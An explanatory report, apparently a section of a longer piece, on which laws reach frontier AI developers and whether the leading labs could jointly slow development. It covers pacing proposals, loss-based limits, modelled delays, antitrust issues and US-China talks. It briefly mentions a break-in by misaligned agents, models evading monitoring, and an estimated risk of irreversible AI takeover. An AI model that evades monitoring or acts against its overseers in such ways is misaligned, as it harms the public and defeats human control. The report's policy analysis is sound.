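| Means | Large US company | US start-up below the thresholds | European developer | Chinese open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act's safety duties | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Only above 10²⁵ FLOP or if designated, and if offered in the EU | Above 10²⁵ FLOP or if designated | As for the start-up, but fines may be hard to collect |
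| Consumer law | Yes | Yes | Yes, where it does business | Where it does business, but hard to enforce |
| Investor law | Yes | Mainly through private investors | Mainly through private investors, unless listed | Stronger if listed, as Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are |
| Staff reports | SB 53 protection | General whistleblower law | EU whistleblower law | No comparable protection known |
| Customers and insurers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paying customers, but not people who download the weights |

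Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents. The act's civil penalties don't apply to it, because they cover only large developers.

Governments may find it easier to act against companies that host open-weight models. An American hosting company has customers, contracts and property within reach of American courts. But acting against hosts doesn't affect people who run the model on their own computers.

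### How new entrants change the share within reach

Large American companies were six of the nine developers within twelve months of the frontier at the end of 2024 (67%), four of eight a year later, and five of ten in August 2026. These five are the companies that SB 53 could reach if all of them have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but outsiders have firm evidence of that only for xAI. If two more Chinese developers and a small American start-up joined the ten, the share would fall to five of thirteen (38%) without California losing power over any developer.

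The EU AI Act could reach more developers. Seven of the ten, including Z.ai and Alibaba, are known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act's safety duties could apply to all seven if they offer such models in the EU.

Counting developers equally can exaggerate the loss, because the five American companies include those with the most capable models and the most computing power. An accident during internal testing, like the Hugging Face break-in, may be most serious at those companies. The share matters more for dangers that any one of the ten developers could cause by publishing a model.

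New entrants also make fixed compute thresholds less effective. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, a newcomer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model a year later with 10²⁵ FLOP and stay outside SB 53. But as training runs grow, more developers cross the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. A lower compute threshold could bring in more developers, but those with less than $500 million in revenue would still face no civil penalties unless California also changed the revenue test.

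## Can the leading developers slow down together while others continue?

The leading developers could probably slow down together for a few months, or perhaps a year, before outsiders caught up. By early December 2026, several had said they wanted to slow down together, but they had not agreed on a joint limit. Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some work independently.

### From a request to a proposed limit

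In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), AI company employees asked for government help because, they argued, competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone. Its website later listed 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, though their signatures don't commit their employers to anything. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, which has joined none of the earlier safety commitments, wrote that he would like developers to voluntarily start designing the tools needed to slow everyone.

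In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but did not propose halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

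*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea the same day. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has also proposed an industry standards body, where the companies could agree on common tests.

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure those steps.

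### What have the companies done?

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei says the evaluators have started work. In November, the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety work.

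As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

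The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled the effect of Anthropic's actions and of the longer wait. The table gives the median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Status | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Under way | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
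| 60–90-day wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | Proposed as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

### Why might six weeks buy only days?

The estimate of two to three days assumes that Anthropic delays the training run but continues its research. The company can spend the six weeks running experiments, training existing models further and improving its methods for the delayed run. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, six weeks of progress makes the same compute about 1.3 times as effective. A run that starts in January could therefore produce a better model than the same run would have in November, which would make up for some of the lost time.

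The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait is shorter but applies to every new model, so its effects add up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the general problem that a restriction achieves little if developers can later catch up to where they would have been without it.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay. The model also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

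*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right if the pause delays a product by six weeks but research by only a few days. But if Anthropic gives up so little of its research lead, the pause is weak evidence that it would agree to give up much more.

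One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed the chips for later stages of training. Outsiders can't tell, but an evaluator who could see the original training schedule might.

A longer waiting period would help more, but still less than Amodei hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using their previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

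### Can developers agree on what to limit?

The members of a pact need a measure they all accept. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

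OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (2.1), and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 2.0). He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

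There may be little time to choose a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea of a shared measure but not of relying on this one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and described three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

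- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.
- A developer can change the number by adjusting its training or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

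| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Developers also can't compare their losses directly, because each uses its own test code and splits text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69 per token, although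 its prediction is no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared secret text would solve this problem but not the three that Kaplan describes.

A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If the leading closed models followed the same pattern, a limit could at most halve the pace. They might not follow it, because a company at the limit would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

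Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests regulating compute instead. Auditors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.

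The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be better in principle. In its example, three companies are each allowed to run an average risk of about 1% a month of an irreversible AI takeover. If those risks were independent, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% after about 17 months. With six companies, it would take about eight and a half months, so each company's limit would have to become stricter as the number of developers grew.

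### Who checks, and what happens to a cheat?

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Evaluators like these could confirm whether a company had started a training run or used a new model too early. They could also tell the other members that everyone had complied without revealing anyone's technical secrets.

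OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. This matters because promises in a repeated game are easier to sustain when others notice a breach quickly.

Once members of a purely voluntary pact noticed a breach, their main option would be to speed up again, which would punish the cheat by giving up the pact's benefits. The AI Futures Project warns that a single defection could return everyone to racing. A smaller response might be more believable, such as the others each resuming just enough work to cancel out the cheat's gain.

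A law could punish only the company that cheated, and it would cover companies that never agreed to the pact. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block a model's internal training as well as its release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

### Would a pact be legal?

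Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products could be one.

A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement to slow down under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Courts also have good reason to be suspicious, because companies that are allowed to slow down dangerous technology together might also slow down safety technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, a case they settled without admitting wrongdoing.

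The developers have some legal ways to cooperate. Each can adopt its own limit, as Anthropic has done, as long as it decides alone. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law that restricts them all. Courts tend to be more lenient towards technical standards than towards agreements to produce less, so a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could probably write shared tests. It would face more legal risk if it told its members when they could train their next models. To allow that, Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the government could try the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defense for some voluntary agreements that the government approves.

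### How long could the leaders wait?

Even if every member keeps its word, a pact can last only until someone outside it catches up. If the leaders stop completely, the longest possible pause is their lead divided by the outsiders' speed, where a speed of 1 means the outsiders progress as fast as they did before the pause.

| Estimate of the lead | Lead in months | Longest pause if outsiders keep their speed | Longest pause if outsiders slow to half speed |
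|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, over the best open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average over the best Chinese models to the end of 2025 | 7 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Amodei, top of the usual range over Chinese models | 12 | 12 months | 24 months |

Other developers would probably slow down too, since they would have fewer new models to distill and methods to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. This implies Chinese developers would progress at one-third to two-thirds of their normal speed.

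The leaders would have to restart before the lead was gone. If outsiders kept their speed, the leaders could stop for only five months to keep two months of a seven-month lead. Slowing down instead of stopping would not gain them more time. At half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, but the leaders would do seven months' work in that time, so they would delay their work by seven months, the same as if they had stopped until the lead was gone.

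How long a joint pause can last depends on how far behind the nearest outsider is, and that outsider might be another American company. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to pause while Meta was two months behind them, the pause could last about two months, however far behind China was. Adding Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines would bring in all six American developers that were within twelve months of the frontier in August 2026, but it would also make a defection more likely. If each member had an independent 5% chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would rise from 14% with three members to 26% with six.

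### Could China join?

The four remaining developers within twelve months of the frontier are all Chinese. A pause of several years would therefore need China's agreement, and American advocates of slowing down disagree about how important that agreement is.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls. Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on slowing down at home. In his view, reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

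The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what a deal might achieve. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who signed the July statement, also wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

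The two governments have made a small start. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side learn of an accident before it spreads, but it would not slow AI development.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Tighter limits on chips and other trade would be an obvious form of pressure. But the same limits protect the American lead, so China would need to believe that the United States would lift them in return for a deal. If it didn't, the threat might only persuade China to build its own chips faster.

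A unilateral pause might set the United States back less than the table suggests. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race ahead, China could steal a superhuman model soon after they build it. Slowing down to work on security might give them a larger lead later.

### Would a pact protect the incumbents?

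oracore.dev's *Anthropic is right*, which supports a pause, acknowledges the objection that a coordinated slowdown could become "a cartel for incumbents" that freezes out smaller developers. Amodei gave critics some material when he wrote that pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown, and Parekh agreed with him, though Nvidia would lose sales if its customers trained fewer models.

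Whether a pact would protect the incumbents depends on whom it restricts. If only the leaders slow down, followers can catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. If everyone faces the same ceiling, followers can match the leaders' models but never overtake them, while the leaders keep their customers, chips and brand names. Compliance costs would also favor larger developers. If evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year, the expense would be minor for Anthropic but would equal 14% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

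Lawmakers could reduce this danger by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability, which would exempt most small developers. The AI Futures Project's compute rule would also be poorly suited to a cartel. Cartels raise prices by selling less, but a company that had to devote 70% of its compute to customers would probably sell more of its existing models at lower prices.
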